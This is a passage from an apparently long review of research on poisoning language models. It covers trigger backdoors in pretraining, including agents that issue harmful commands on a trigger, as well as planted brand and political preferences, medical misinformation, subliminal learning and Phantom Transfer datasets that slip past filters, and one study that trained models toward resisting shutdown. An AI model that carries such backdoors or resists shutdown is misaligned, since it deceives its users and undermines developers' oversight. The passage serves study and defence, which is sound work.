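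The training curves help to explain why 100 documents were too few. Anthropic's charts plot perplexity after the trigger against the number of poisoned documents the model had seen. Perplexity stays low at first and then climbs steeply. The climb starts after about 100 to 125 documents in the 7B and 13B models, and after about 150 to 250 in the 600M model. A run with only 100 poisoned documents ends before the climb starts. The amount of clean text between poisoned documents made little difference, perhaps because larger models, which are trained on more clean text, also learn more from each example.

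The number of poisoned documents needed is only "near-constant" across model sizes. With 250 documents, the 600M model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlapped. The team tested only three document counts, so the minimum for this backdoor could be between 100 and 250, and it may be somewhat lower for the larger models.

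It is also unclear whether documents are the right thing to count. Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents, and their gibberish backdoor became clearly effective somewhere between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens. For Souly and colleagues, the range was 168,000 to 420,000. The two studies roughly agree on the amount of poisoned text, although an attacker copying Zhang's method would need many more documents. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned page a place in the training data could simply make the page longer.

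The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, mentions backdoors that make a model leak sensitive data, but the experiments did not include any. Anthropic is more careful in its announcement and describes the behaviours as low-stakes.

### What continued clean training does

To test a different behaviour without another set of full training runs, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had released copies from many points in its training. They planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish, since any incoherent output counts as gibberish.

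Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The team also trained copies of the model from early, halfway through and very late in training on the same number of poisoned batches (a batch is the group of samples used for one update of the model). All three learned the backdoor about equally fast, so earlier training on clean text didn't protect the model. Putting many poisoned samples in one batch made each sample less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

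They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could find no pattern from only three mixtures. In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the backdoor was still there when training finished. Clean training also made that backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which would make developers less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

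Post-training aimed at the behaviour worked far better. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They meant this to simulate safety training, in which developers know beforehand that they don't want harmful answers. The comparison is weaker for other backdoors, since a developer who doesn't know that a model will switch languages on cue has no reason to train against it.

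Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training. The evidence that it does comes from Zhang and colleagues, but the smallest dose whose effect persisted in their experiments was a million tokens. That is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly's documents, so neither study shows that the effect of 250 documents would last. Hu and colleagues cite both studies as showing that poison survives fine-tuning and preference training, but only Zhang's does.

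### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model Meta had already trained, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned samples needed hardly changed when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to make it switch to German in more than 80% of tests, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

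The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team raised the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the model, the number of poisoned samples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 20. The order of the samples also mattered. When Llama saw all the poison first, the backdoor gradually faded and had almost disappeared after 100,000 harmless samples. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset controls neither the learning rate nor the order, so the number of poisoned samples required is hard to predict.

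### Brand preferences that faded

The gibberish backdoor is easy to measure, but few attackers would profit from it. Graf and colleagues returned to trying to make a model prefer one brand to another. They used three of Zhang's pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65M to 1.3B parameters, on text from the web portion of Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model's training data contained slanted text about only one pair.

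For the test, they gave the models new questions, each with two answers that were identical except for swapped brand names. The score is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The clean 1.3B model scored 52.5%, and the one trained with 0.1% of tokens poisoned scored 71.5%, a shift of 19.0 points. After clean fine-tuning on the chat and safety parts of the Dolci dataset, the shift was only 2.6 points.

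| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, models of all sizes shifted by about the same amount. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Even the 2.6 points may be partly noise. At 1.3B, the shifts after fine-tuning were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points for poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. If the poison still had an effect after fine-tuning, a hundred times as much should presumably have caused a larger shift. All three shifts are positive, but Graf and colleagues calculated them against the same clean model, which had the lowest score of the clean models at the five sizes. If that score was low by chance, all three shifts look larger than they are.

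The results before fine-tuning are much clearer. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the text, because the larger models were trained on more text and therefore on more poison at the same rate. The 65M model was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens, and the 1.3B model on about 520,000.

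The team also compared poison laid out as a chat with two plainer layouts. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, all three shifted the 1.3B model by 18 to 19 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the plainest layout had no effect. This suggests that fine-tuning may erase plain-text poison more easily, although plain text is also easier to hide in a web page.

### Why Zhang's preferences lasted

Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training, while Graf and colleagues found that they nearly vanished. Both teams compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so the measurement method probably isn't the main reason their results differ.

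Graf's team probably used enough poison, too. Zhang's 100 comparisons shared 100 million poisoned tokens, or about a million each. At the same poisoning rate, Graf's largest models, which lost the preference, were trained on about 52 million for a single pair of brands, some 50 times as many.

Model size doesn't explain much either. Zhang's models went up to 7B, but they included 604M and 1B models, close in size to those in which the preferences in Graf's experiment faded most. Graf's larger models also lost more of the shift, so if that trend continued, Zhang's 7B model would probably have lost nearly all of it.

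The most plausible explanation is post-training. Graf's team used parts of Dolci, a recent and very large collection, and went through the data twice. Zhang's team used two older public datasets, which were probably smaller and less varied. Longer fine-tuning is more likely to change how a model answers questions about products, whether or not anyone intends it to. Zhang's models went through an extra stage, preference training, but it reused the same two datasets.

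The range of subjects may matter too. Zhang's models were each trained on 100 different comparisons and might have learned something general about one-sided answers, while Graf's were each trained on only one. Graf's average covers just three pairs of famous brands, so it could also depend a lot on which pairs the team chose. Putting the same poisoned models through both versions of post-training would separate these explanations without any new pretraining.

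A simpler reason the gibberish backdoor might outlast a brand preference is that clean fine-tuning data contains ordinary questions but not the attacker's trigger. This data can gradually change how a model compares two cars, but it has no examples of how to respond to the trigger.

### Agents that act on a trigger

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could affect an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% of tokens poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents. The poison was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when it encountered a trigger.

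The backdoor survived all three stages, and it was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger.

These percentages count a test prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, which is an unusual definition. An agent that misbehaved in one attempt out of ten would score about 97% if the attempts were independent. In single attempts, the 4B model issued the command 50.9% of the time and the 1.7B model 10.9%. Hu and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that an agent in use may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This seems reasonable as a measure of danger, but the 32-attempt percentages can't be compared with those from studies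 that count single answers.

The growth with size appears by either count, though it rests on three sizes, and the 1.7B model's scores ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs. The wording of the poison mattered even more than size. At 4B, with the same dose and trigger, documents written another way gave 3.2% instead of 92.7%. A weak result in one of these experiments may therefore mean only that the researchers wrote the poison badly.

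Fine-tuning had the opposite effect here to that in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Before fine-tuning, the 4B model scored 30.2% on average because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the score rose to 92.0%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have underestimated the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and no agent of any size issued the command. With 2,500 documents, a 4B agent issued it for 1.4% of prompts, in a single run and with the less effective trigger. Making a model take an action after long post-training therefore seems to require far more poison than making a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish.

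### Medical falsehoods in a public corpus

False medical claims are a more realistic poison than gibberish, and they don't need a trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted such claims in a popular public training dataset. Even a small amount of this misinformation could produce models that endanger patients, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site for patient safety (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

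*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical uses of language models, reports that with misinformation in 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The effect is modest, but the share of poisoned data was a hundredth of that in Zhang's experiment with false facts. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so an attacker would have had many places to put false claims.

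Alber's team also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because it checks answers, it can catch false claims whether they come from poison or from ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't locate the poison in the dataset. It also depends on an agreed body of facts, so it couldn't establish that a model favours Boeing too much.

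### Larger models, longer training and subtler aims

Commercial models can be far larger than 13B, and the effect of size varied between experiments. The gibberish backdoor took about the same number of documents at every size. Larger agents were more vulnerable, but brand preferences faded more completely after fine-tuning in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, since they saw no sign of the trend levelling off at 4B. That may hold for backdoors like theirs, but there is less reason to expect it for untriggered shifts.

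Developers also train for much longer than these researchers could. A 7B model trained on all six trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix would get about 860 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in most of Souly and colleagues' runs. Experiments with half and double the usual amount of text are a narrow basis for predicting what happens at 40 times as much. Some evidence suggests that the length of training matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which models were trained on gibberish and language-switching poison and tested every 500 steps. The relation between the dose and the effect changed during training as well as with model size. Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage on more selective text, as Olmo 3's did, and Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

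The choice of behaviours may be the most important limitation for anyone worried about slanted opinions. Researchers chose gibberish partly because they can measure it before any post-training. Anthropic notes that backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code have proved harder to plant, and may need more documents. The experiments on preferences used blunt claims that one brand was better, and scored the models on prepared answers. A slight bias towards a company, expressed in the model's own words and only on some questions, would be harder to plant and to measure.

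Only companies that train very large models could settle the questions about size and length directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their big training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones survive to the end. This would add little to the cost of runs the companies already planned. It would reveal less about slanted opinions, unless the companies were willing to plant those too.

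## Fine-tuning experiments on sentiment and preference

Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in pretraining data, but fine-tuning the models on clean data nearly erased those preferences. An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data avoids much of this problem because less clean training follows. Fine-tuning experiments are also cheaper than pretraining experiments, so researchers have used them to test many more topics, amounts of poison and models.

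### Instruction datasets that anyone could add to

Some early datasets for teaching models to follow instructions pooled tasks from many contributors. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, encouraged anyone to submit tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied how much damage a dishonest contributor could do. They tried to make a model classify any text mentioning a chosen name as positive, even if the text was hostile.

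The team fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 samples each, five about sentiment and five about toxic comments. They poisoned half of these datasets. They tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. Four were about sentiment, in areas such as products and food, and nine were about hate speech, attacks on people's identity and similar abuse. For each task, they inserted the name into texts with a negative label and counted how often the model called the text positive or harmless.

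With 100 poisoned samples, about 2% of the training data, the 3B model misjudged 92.8% of the texts. Those samples had false labels, which a careful reviewer could have caught. But with 100 correctly labelled poisoned samples the error rate was still 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. The models were as accurate as before on texts without the name. A developer who used such a model to filter toxic comments would let through a lot of abuse aimed at one person, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

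Larger models were easier to poison in this way. The 100 correctly labelled samples produced an error rate of only 24.8% in the 770M model. But when the team tried to make models fail at every kind of task involving the name, such as translation or summarising, the 11B model resisted better than the 770M model. So even within one study, the effect of model size depended on the planted behaviour.

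In that second experiment, the poison also had a larger effect when it was spread over more tasks. With 756 poisoned samples in two tasks, adding the name to a test question lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number of samples spread over 36 tasks, the drop was between 43 and 46 points. Someone who wants to affect everything the model does may therefore achieve little by contributing one or two tasks to a pooled dataset.

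### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines the text models wrote, whereas Wan and colleagues mostly measured which label a model chose. In its method, AutoPoison, a teacher model is asked to answer ordinary instructions and include a brand name in each answer. Each poisoned sample pairs the original instruction with the promotional answer and leaves out the request to mention the brand.

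The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a 52,000-sample dataset and fine-tuned models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on it. They then gave the models 15,011 human-written instructions from a different dataset and measured the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's, their main example. Mentions increased with the poison rate, and larger models were more susceptible. A made-up brand had an even stronger effect than McDonald's. The answers remained fluent but were not always sensible. For example, one model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies.

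Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tried to change the opinions a model expresses by making it respond to every question on a chosen topic as if the question came with an extra instruction, such as to be subtly more negative about Joe Biden. They call this instruction a virtual prompt because no user types it. They also call the attack a backdoor, but the only cue is the topic, so it is an untriggered shift.

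The researchers had an OpenAI model answer questions on the topic while following the extra instruction, then removed the instruction from the samples. They put 520 of these samples into Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers, for a poison rate of 1%. They then fine-tuned a 7B model on this data, asked it 200 new open-ended questions on the topic, and had ChatGPT rate the tone of each answer. The table gives the share of answers with the planted tone. The middle column is for a model whose training data included the questions from the poisoned samples with normal answers.

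| Topic and planted tone | Clean model | Same questions, normal answers | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 34.5% | 73.0% |

In the middle column, which serves as a control, extra questions about a topic hardly changed the model's tone, so the shift came from the slant in the answers.

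A small amount of poisoned data was enough to affect the model's answers about Biden. With 26 poisoned samples, or 0.05% of the dataset, 26% of those answers were negative, and with 52 samples, 40% were. The share stopped rising once poisoned samples made up more than 1% of the dataset. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because some questions can't be answered negatively, such as those that ask for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements.

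The researchers also suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to turn negative because pretraining had already exposed the model to so much text about it. The teacher model's own answers may be a simpler explanation. When the researchers gave the teacher the extra instruction openly, 44% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 76.5% about OpenAI and 34% about abortion. The poisoned model came within five percentage points of its teacher on all three topics. Most of the difference between topics could therefore come from how slanted the teacher's answers were, and a teacher that criticised abortion more often might have produced a stronger effect.

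The slant also lowered the quality of the answers about Biden, which GPT-4 rated at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. Quality on unrelated questions hardly changed, so a developer who ran only general tests probably wouldn't notice the problem, though one who tested the right topic might. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Of its answers about Biden, 29% were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

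In all these experiments, the poisoned samples mention their target, so a curator who searched the dataset for Biden or McDonald's would find them but might not recognise them as poison.

### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student became much more likely to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

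*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. In each case, the student was a copy of the model that generated the numbers.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell to nearly zero when Cloud's team trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o. A common explanation is that the teacher and student need the same starting point. The hidden preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student that started with the same parameters can best imitate those numbers by changing in the same way as the teacher, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the same numbers might have no connection with owls.

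If subliminal learning worked only under these conditions, it would be a weak way to poison a public dataset. An attacker would have to guess which model people would train, and few people would use a dataset of random-looking numbers.

The effect may also depend on the method of fine-tuning. Researchers often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, because it requires less computing power and memory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the results with GPT models can't establish whether the effect depends on LoRA.

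### Ordinary answers with a hidden preference

Phantom Transfer adapts subliminal learning to a dataset people might really download. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, write new answers to Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They also required it to keep its answers short.

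The team then removed every sample that revealed the target. They compiled about 100 text patterns for each target, including indirect references such as "Parliament" for the UK, and discarded any sample that matched. They also had a language model, given details of how the attack worked, read each sample three times, and dropped the sample if it found even slight favour towards the target on any reading. The remaining samples looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one sample in the pro-UK version converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

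For a clean baseline, the teacher answered the same instructions briefly, without being told to love anything. The researchers fine-tuned four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B) on each kind of data. They then asked each student to name its favourite leader, religion and so on, in 50 different ways, and counted how often it named the target.

Students trained on the poisoned data often named the target, in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. Students trained on the clean data almost never did, and since they had also learned to be brief, brevity can't explain the difference. GPT-4.1, trained on Gemma's answers, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the UK 50% and Stalin 33%. (These figures are for datasets from which the team had removed a random tenth of the samples, as a control for its tests of filters.) So the preference passed between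 models from different companies, which had not happened with the numbers.

The main exception was that GPT-4.1, as the teacher, produced no effective dataset for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the model's training led it to avoid playing a Stalin admirer.

They later trained three more students on datasets of 20,000 samples from Gemma 3, and the results varied much more. Clean versions of these students never named the target.

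| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

With 50 questions, 6% is about three answers. No student was consistently more vulnerable than the others. Qwen had the highest score for Reagan and the lowest for Catholicism, while Gemma 4 tended toward the opposite pattern. Oddly, the weakest result came from Gemma 4, the student most closely related to the teacher. If a shared starting point still mattered, one would expect Gemma 4 to show the strongest result.

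In another experiment, the team made a 10,000-sample dataset for each of 30 public figures, including scientists, athletes and activists, and used the datasets to train Gemma 3 models of three sizes. Training increased the models' preference for many of the figures, and for more of them in the 27B model than in the smaller ones. Figures that a model already favored tended to gain more, but this pattern was weak, especially at 27B. An attacker could expect the method to work on some targets without knowing in advance which ones.

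### Clean data dilutes the hidden preference

The datasets in the main experiments contained only poisoned samples. To test the effect of adding clean data, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean samples in various proportions, with Catholicism as the target and Gemma 3 as the student. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both had a poison rate of 40%, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number.

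Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors, but the two results are compatible. A hidden preference slightly affects many kinds of ordinary answers, so training on clean answers to similar questions can weaken it. Clean data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't counteract the backdoor in the same way.

If the pattern holds for larger datasets, it limits what an attacker can do to a developer who mixes many sources, but it doesn't protect someone who fine-tunes a model on a single downloaded dataset. For example, if an attacker added 52,000 of these samples to the 2.1 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT, the samples would make up about 2.4% of the combined dataset, far below 40%.

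Hiding a preference seems to take more poisoned samples than planting it openly. Yan and colleagues needed only 26 samples in 52,000, but each sample openly discussed the target. Phantom Transfer's samples don't mention the target, but they have to make up much of the dataset. Openly slanted samples would therefore suit an attacker who contributes to someone else's dataset, while samples that hide the preference would suit one who publishes their own.

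The effect also depended on how open-ended the instructions were. The team sorted Alpaca's instructions by how many different good answers each one allows. With 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended instructions, it did so less than 20% of the time. A story can be written in more ways than a sum can be answered, which gives the teacher more chances to leave traces of its preference. Still, adding poisoned answers to the narrowest questions strengthened the effect more than adding clean ones did.

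No one yet knows what those traces are. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn many of the same associations in pretraining, and so all link certain turns of phrase to Catholicism or Reagan. This would explain why the preference can pass between unrelated models, and why paraphrasing the answers often failed to remove it.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain. They pushed the teacher's internal activity in the direction associated with the preference, instead of telling it what to love, and didn't filter the results. Many of the answers openly praised the target, but the students trained on them usually chose it, or something similar, less than 20% of the time, well below the rate for the carefully filtered data. The amount of visible praise in a dataset is apparently a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

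The team also built a version with a trigger, in which the preference appeared mainly when the question mentioned a particular politician. Half of that dataset was clean. None of the filters they tried reliably stopped the basic attack, but asking the finished model about its preferences often exposed it.

### Choosing samples instead of forging them

An attacker may be able to poison a dataset without writing new samples. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that choosing which samples of an existing dataset to keep can be enough. The experiments used preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one.

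Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a model to score every sample. Suppose the model considers the better answer twice as likely as the worse one. If it is told that it loves owls, the ratio might change to 2.2, even though the question has nothing to do with animals. The score is the change in the logarithm of this ratio:

log 2.2 − log 2 ≈ 0.095

A positive score means an owl lover would be slightly more inclined to agree with the sample. The researchers train a student model on only the highest-scoring samples.

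Shetty (2026), a co-author of the paper *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describes the main tests in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The team scored Tulu 2.5, a standard public preference dataset, with a 7B OLMo 2 model, kept the top-scoring tenth, and removed anything that mentioned the target animal. Student models trained on the remaining samples then answered ten general-knowledge questions 100 times each. When asked for budgeting advice, one student warned of the elephant in the bushes, meaning large unexpected bills. In another test, the team kept only English samples and still got students to reply in a different language. According to the paper's abstract, the same selected samples worked on models with different architectures.

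The explanation relies on a regularity that some of the same researchers had found earlier. Let *s* be a standing instruction to the model, *p* a question and *r* an answer. The probability of the answer then follows, approximately, a simple rule:

log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ ⟨φ(*s*), ψ(*p*, *r*)⟩

φ turns the instruction into a vector (a list of numbers), and ψ does the same for the question and answer together. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. These vectors have around 10,000 dimensions, very few given how many instructions and answers are possible. Loving owls is a direction, the difference between φ with the owl instruction and φ with no instruction. Every sample in a dataset points slightly towards or away from that direction.

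Fine-tuning moves the model roughly along the sum of its samples' vectors. Suppose 10,000 samples each pull the model by 0.05 towards owls and by 1 in some random direction. The random pulls mostly cancel out, leaving a total of only about √10,000 = 100, while the pulls towards owls add up to 500. The dataset therefore pulls the model mostly towards owls, even though no single sample looks like a statement about them. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes with the same title as the paper, concludes that anyone who audits a dataset has to consider its combined effect, not just individual samples.

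Aden-Ali and colleagues also explain why they used preference data. The samples in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset all push the model strongly towards what the dataset is meant to teach, which can mask their smaller effects. In preference data, the difference between the two answers to a question varies more from sample to sample, so there is more variety to select from.

The theory explains transfer between models by assuming that ψ is about the same in all of them. If so, Cloud's number sequences should also have worked across models, but they mostly didn't. Perhaps models process ordinary language in much more similar ways than they process strings of numbers.

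### Is a selected dataset poisoned?

The attacker only deletes samples, so the selected tenth contains genuine questions and answers that whoever collected the data would recognise. Deletion alone falls outside NIST's definition of poisoning, though Fendley and colleagues treat it as a form of poisoning.

It seems more sensible to count the selection of real samples as poisoning. The attacker chooses which samples the model will train on in order to change its behaviour, and using real samples leaves the victim no better off. This definition is awkward because honest curators do almost the same thing. They routinely use a model to score a large dataset and publish the highest-scoring tenth. If the scoring model had a preference, the curator could pass it on without knowing, and only intent would separate this from an attack.

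Selection also defeats the protections that official guidance recommends. Each sample would match a hash of the original, and the record of where it came from would be accurate. To notice the attack, a user would have to compare the selection with the full dataset and ask why these samples were chosen, which is possible only if the publisher names the source. But the attacker has to control the whole selection, because someone who only contributes to another person's dataset can't remove the samples that have the opposite effect.

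### How well the results hold up elsewhere

Other researchers have since used both methods. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports selecting preference samples to make models more sycophantic or more malicious. Every student model moved in the intended direction compared with both the original model and a model trained on randomly selected samples. The comparison with random selection shows that the choice of samples mattered, not just the extra training.

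In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and preferring academia. They used only about 150 samples per dataset and a 1.7B-parameter student model. Both methods worked best on preferences. Phantom Transfer worked on preferences even when the answers didn't have to be short, which suggests that it doesn't depend on brevity. Selection produced one dataset for each behaviour, and only four of the eight passed the team's checks. The team had expected this because they applied selection to ordinary fine-tuning data rather than preference pairs.

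They also caution that the effects of their datasets, including those made by other methods, were often modest, and that some datasets that had changed a model's behaviour did not do so when the team trained on them again. Draganov and colleagues say that computing costs limited their tests of statistical significance to averages over many runs. A single figure, such as the 6% for Gemma 4, could change noticeably if the experiment were repeated.

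Training settings may explain some of the variation. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that regularization, a set of standard techniques for keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, can strengthen subliminal learning. The paper covers number sequences, Phantom Transfer's released data and selected preference pairs. Ye's and Draganov's teams both used LoRA for the open models they trained. If subliminal learning depends on LoRA, their results might not hold for developers who fine-tune all of a model's parameters.

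### Naming a favourite and giving biased advice

The studies differ a good deal in how closely their tests resemble everyday use. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president might still describe his tax policy fairly. Someone trying to influence the public would care more about the description, since few people ask a chatbot for its favourite president.

| Study | What the model does | What counts as success |
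|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Labels hostile texts that contain a name | It calls the text positive or harmless |
| Shu and colleagues | Follows 15,011 varied instructions | It mentions the brand |
| Yan and colleagues | Answers 200 open-ended questions on a topic | The answer has the planted tone |
| Draganov and colleagues | Names its favourite, in 50 wordings | It names the target |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | Answers ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each | It mentions the animal |

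Three of these studies test everyday answers, but two of those only count mentions, favourable or not. When one of Shu's models was asked for an unpopular opinion, it replied that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain, and this counted as a success for the attack. A mention also doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, since budgeting advice that strangely mentions an elephant can be just as good.

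Yan and colleagues come closest to measuring biased advice, because they rated the tone of full answers to realistic questions. They used ChatGPT for the ratings, and a negative answer isn't always unfair, but a rise in negative answers from 0% to 44.5% on the same questions is hard to explain without bias. Bowen and colleagues also judged written text in their later experiment with biased news. The pretraining studies of brand preference instead compared the probabilities of prepared answers, which is weaker evidence of what a user would read.

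The best evidence of biased answers therefore comes from poison that openly discusses its target. Phantom Transfer is the attack that best fits a carefully curated dataset, but the main evidence for it is the favourites a model names when asked. Draganov and colleagues also asked for the model's least favourite, to check whether it had simply become more likely to say the target's name in any context. But a real preference could still be too weak to affect a longer answer. The datasets are public, so another team could train a student model on the pro-Reagan version, ask it 200 ordinary questions about American politics, and rate the answers as Yan's team did.

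## Experiments on toxicity and harmful conduct

Poisoned data could also make a model abusive or dangerous. Researchers use words like "toxic" and "harmful" when a model writes abusive language, helps with requests it should refuse, or misbehaves on subjects its training data never mentioned. These problems can occur separately. For example, a polite model can still explain how to build a weapon.

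### Toxic sentences after a trigger

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on short passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a trigger phrase near the start and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic comment from a public dataset. A classifier then estimated the probability that each output was toxic. The average was 0.29 for prompts with the trigger and 0.03 for prompts without it.

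The paper calls the 0.29 an attack success rate, but it is an average probability. The model might have been plainly abusive in 29% of its outputs, or the classifier might have given all of them a low probability of being toxic. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.00 on both kinds of prompt, so the poison may also have made the model slightly more toxic without the trigger, though only a clean baseline could confirm this.

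The study mainly aimed to find where in the model the backdoor is located. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, each with an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. The MLPs in the early layers mattered most to the backdoor. When the researchers froze a single MLP so that fine-tuning couldn't change it, the average toxicity after the trigger fell from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Freezing reduced toxicity at all four layers they tried, including late ones, so a developer wouldn't need to know the trigger or where the backdoor would form. But it only weakened the backdoor, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that the results may not hold for larger models or subtler attacks.

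### What happens if curators delete toxic text

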